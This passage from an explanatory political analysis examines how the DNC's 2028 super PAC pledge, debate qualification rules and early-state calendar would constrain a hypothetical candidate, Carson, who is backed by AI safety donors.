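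Each campaign names a representative who can report spending to the DNC. If the party agrees that an ad violates the pledge, it asks the candidate who benefits to denounce the ad in a statement. A public tracker on the party's website lists the complaints and denunciations. This account comes from CNN, which Hot Air's *Dems Already Turning 2028 Debates Into Leftist Struggle Session* (2026) quotes at length. The statement denouncing an ad has standard wording, so a candidate can't use it to thank the donors while appearing to criticize them.

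The pledge also covers ads that ran before a candidate entered the race. If someone reports such an ad and the DNC finds that it violates the pledge, the candidate has to denounce it after launching a campaign.

A candidate who breaks the rules stays out of the debates until they denounce the spending, end it or pay it back, depending on the violation. Common Dreams presents repayment as the remedy when a candidate has authorized super PAC spending. But the rule it quotes requires a refund to "the spending party committee," so it seems more likely to cover advertising by a state or local Democratic party. The pledge also restricts such advertising and bans joint fundraising with party committees during the primaries.

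### What the pledge would require of Carson

The pledge does not disqualify a candidate for having founded a super PAC. Public First's midterm advertising supported candidates for other offices, so Carson would not have to denounce it, although rivals would certainly ask him to.

Carson's difficulties would start when someone advertised for him. Suppose a new super PAC bought $3 million of pro-Carson television time in South Carolina in the autumn of 2027. Ro Khanna's campaign could report it the next morning. Carson would sign the standard statement denouncing it, and his name would appear on the tracker, but he could still debate. The super PAC could keep advertising, and he would have to denounce it again if the DNC asked.

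The only downside of this is embarrassment, which for Carson could be considerable. Most candidates could truthfully say they had never met the people behind such an ad. Carson would be denouncing donors who had urged him to run, for using a method he had taught them, so voters might reasonably doubt that he meant it.

The rules on early spending also matter a lot to Carson, because outside advertising would help him most in the spring of 2027, when hardly anyone will have heard of him and he will need to register in polls to qualify for the first debate. After launching his campaign, he could denounce the ads and still keep any support they had won him. But if he had asked for them, or told donors when he wanted them, he would have a much more serious problem under federal law.

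How the main kinds of spending would fare under both sets of rules:

| Spending during the primaries | Federal law | DNC pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs and Democracy advertises for Carson | Probably illegal with unlimited donations | Carson must denounce it |
| A new super PAC, independent of Carson, advertises for him | Legal | Carson must denounce it |
| Public First Action runs ads about AI testing that mention no candidate | Probably legal if Carson has no part in them | Not covered |
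| An Anthropic employee gives Carson's campaign $3,500 | Legal | Not covered |

The third kind is the biggest gap. Public First Action could run many television ads in early states about the dangers of AI and the need for federal testing, without mentioning a candidate. Anthropic's donations might pay for some of them, since the company gave the money for public education. If voters became more worried about AI, Carson might benefit, but so might Khanna and any other candidate with a similar policy. For donors who care more about the issue than about Carson, these ads may be a better use of money than a super PAC devoted to him.

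Carson's campaign could also use the complaint process to report ads if Leading the Future attacked him. It is less clear who would then have to denounce the ads, since in a field of 15 candidates the other 14 might all benefit slightly. Attacks by the industry's super PAC would probably help Carson anyway, because they would make him look less like the candidate of AI money.

### Whether the pledge can work

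Many Democratic strategists think the pledge can't work. Danielle Butterfield, who leads the super PAC Priorities USA, told POLITICO that it was confusing and "not enforceable" and would weaken the party in the general election. Rob Flaherty, who has worked on several presidential campaigns, admired the intention but thought the pledge would expose candidates to accusations of hypocrisy later. Hot Air's *Politico* (2026) quotes both. According to Mother Jones, an adviser to one possible candidate predicted that someone would ignore the rules and then many others would too.

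Democratic candidates last tried to keep super PACs out of a presidential primary in the 2020 race. Their informal agreement to refuse super PAC help fell apart, and Joe Biden won the nomination without ever joining it (The Week's *What are Democrats planning for their 2028 primaries?*). Jaime Harrison, Martin's predecessor, complained in 2025 that super PACs would do whatever they wanted no matter what the party resolved. But by the following November, HuffPost listed him among those expected to endorse the pledge.

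Martin admits much of this. He called the pledge "not a perfect solution" and said it would not end dark money, but argued that the party has to live by its values. The DNC also says that it has no legal power to ban super PACs. It hopes to save some of the money for the general election.

The pledge won't keep super PACs out of the primaries, as its critics say, but it can keep candidates out of the debates. This matters most to candidates who need the exposure. Gavin Newsom would still be famous if he missed a debate, but Carson would need to appear in all of them, so he would have to comply even if better-known candidates got away with defying the party.

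The operatives POLITICO quoted also warned that the pledge favors politicians who already have federal campaign accounts, many small donors or personal fortunes. Senators can move money left over from their last campaigns into a presidential one, and Governor JB Pritzker is a billionaire. Carson has none of these advantages. He would start far behind unless he had the help of a super PAC, which he would have to keep apologizing for.

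### Debates and the calendar

The DNC plans 12 debates, five in 2027, beginning in June and July, and seven in 2028, ending in March. Each can include up to 20 candidates, whom the party will split at random over two nights if necessary, according to CBS News' *Democrats announce plans for 12 debates starting in June for 2028 race*. Candidates must also agree not to appear together at other events, the New York Times reported. An AI safety group therefore could not get around the thresholds by inviting Carson and several rivals to its own forum.

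The DNC expects to announce further details in January 2027. It has said only that the qualifying standards will resemble those for 2020 and include polls and grassroots fundraising (Action News Jax's *Democrats plan 12 debates for their 2028 presidential primary*). In 2019 a candidate could qualify for the first debate with either 65,000 donors or 1 percent in three polls. By September the party required both 130,000 donors and 2 percent in four polls.

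If the party required 65,000 donors again, the 5,715 people who could supply Carson's $20 million would be less than a tenth of the number he needed. If he launched at the beginning of February, he would have about four and a half months to reach the threshold, so he would need almost 500 new donors a day. Yang reached 65,000 donors 16 months into his campaign.

Carson's campaign might be able to attract some of the donors by paying them. In 2023 Doug Burgum, a wealthy Republican governor, offered $20 gift cards to people who gave his campaign $1, and he qualified for the debate. Attracting 65,000 people that way would cost $1.3 million. Donations from 372 supporters giving the maximum could cover that, and AI company employees could plausibly provide them. But the DNC could ban this, and it would look bad for a candidate whose main weakness is that his support comes from rich people.

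Polls may be the harder test for Carson because pollsters usually ask about a fixed list of names. He would have to persuade them to add his before anyone could choose him.

The first six states to vote will be South Carolina, Nevada, New Hampshire, New Mexico, Michigan and Virginia. South Carolina votes on January 22, 2028, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and Virginia on February 29. Black and Latino voters and union members are important in the early contests, and Carson has no evident following among them outside Oklahoma. New Mexico might suit him better, since it has many Native American voters and he is a Cherokee citizen who once ran the tribe's businesses. Virginia might also suit him better, since he used to teach there, many military families live there, and data centers are a constant subject of local debate. But both states vote late in the early period, and many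 little-known candidates run out of money before then.

New Hampshire would appeal to a candidate who can't pay for much television, because its voters are used to meeting presidential candidates in person, but competing there could be risky. State law requires New Hampshire to hold the country's first primary, while the party has placed it third. If the state holds its primary early anyway, it will lose delegates and pay a $270,000 fine, and any candidate who takes part will lose access to the debates, according to Ballotpedia (2026).
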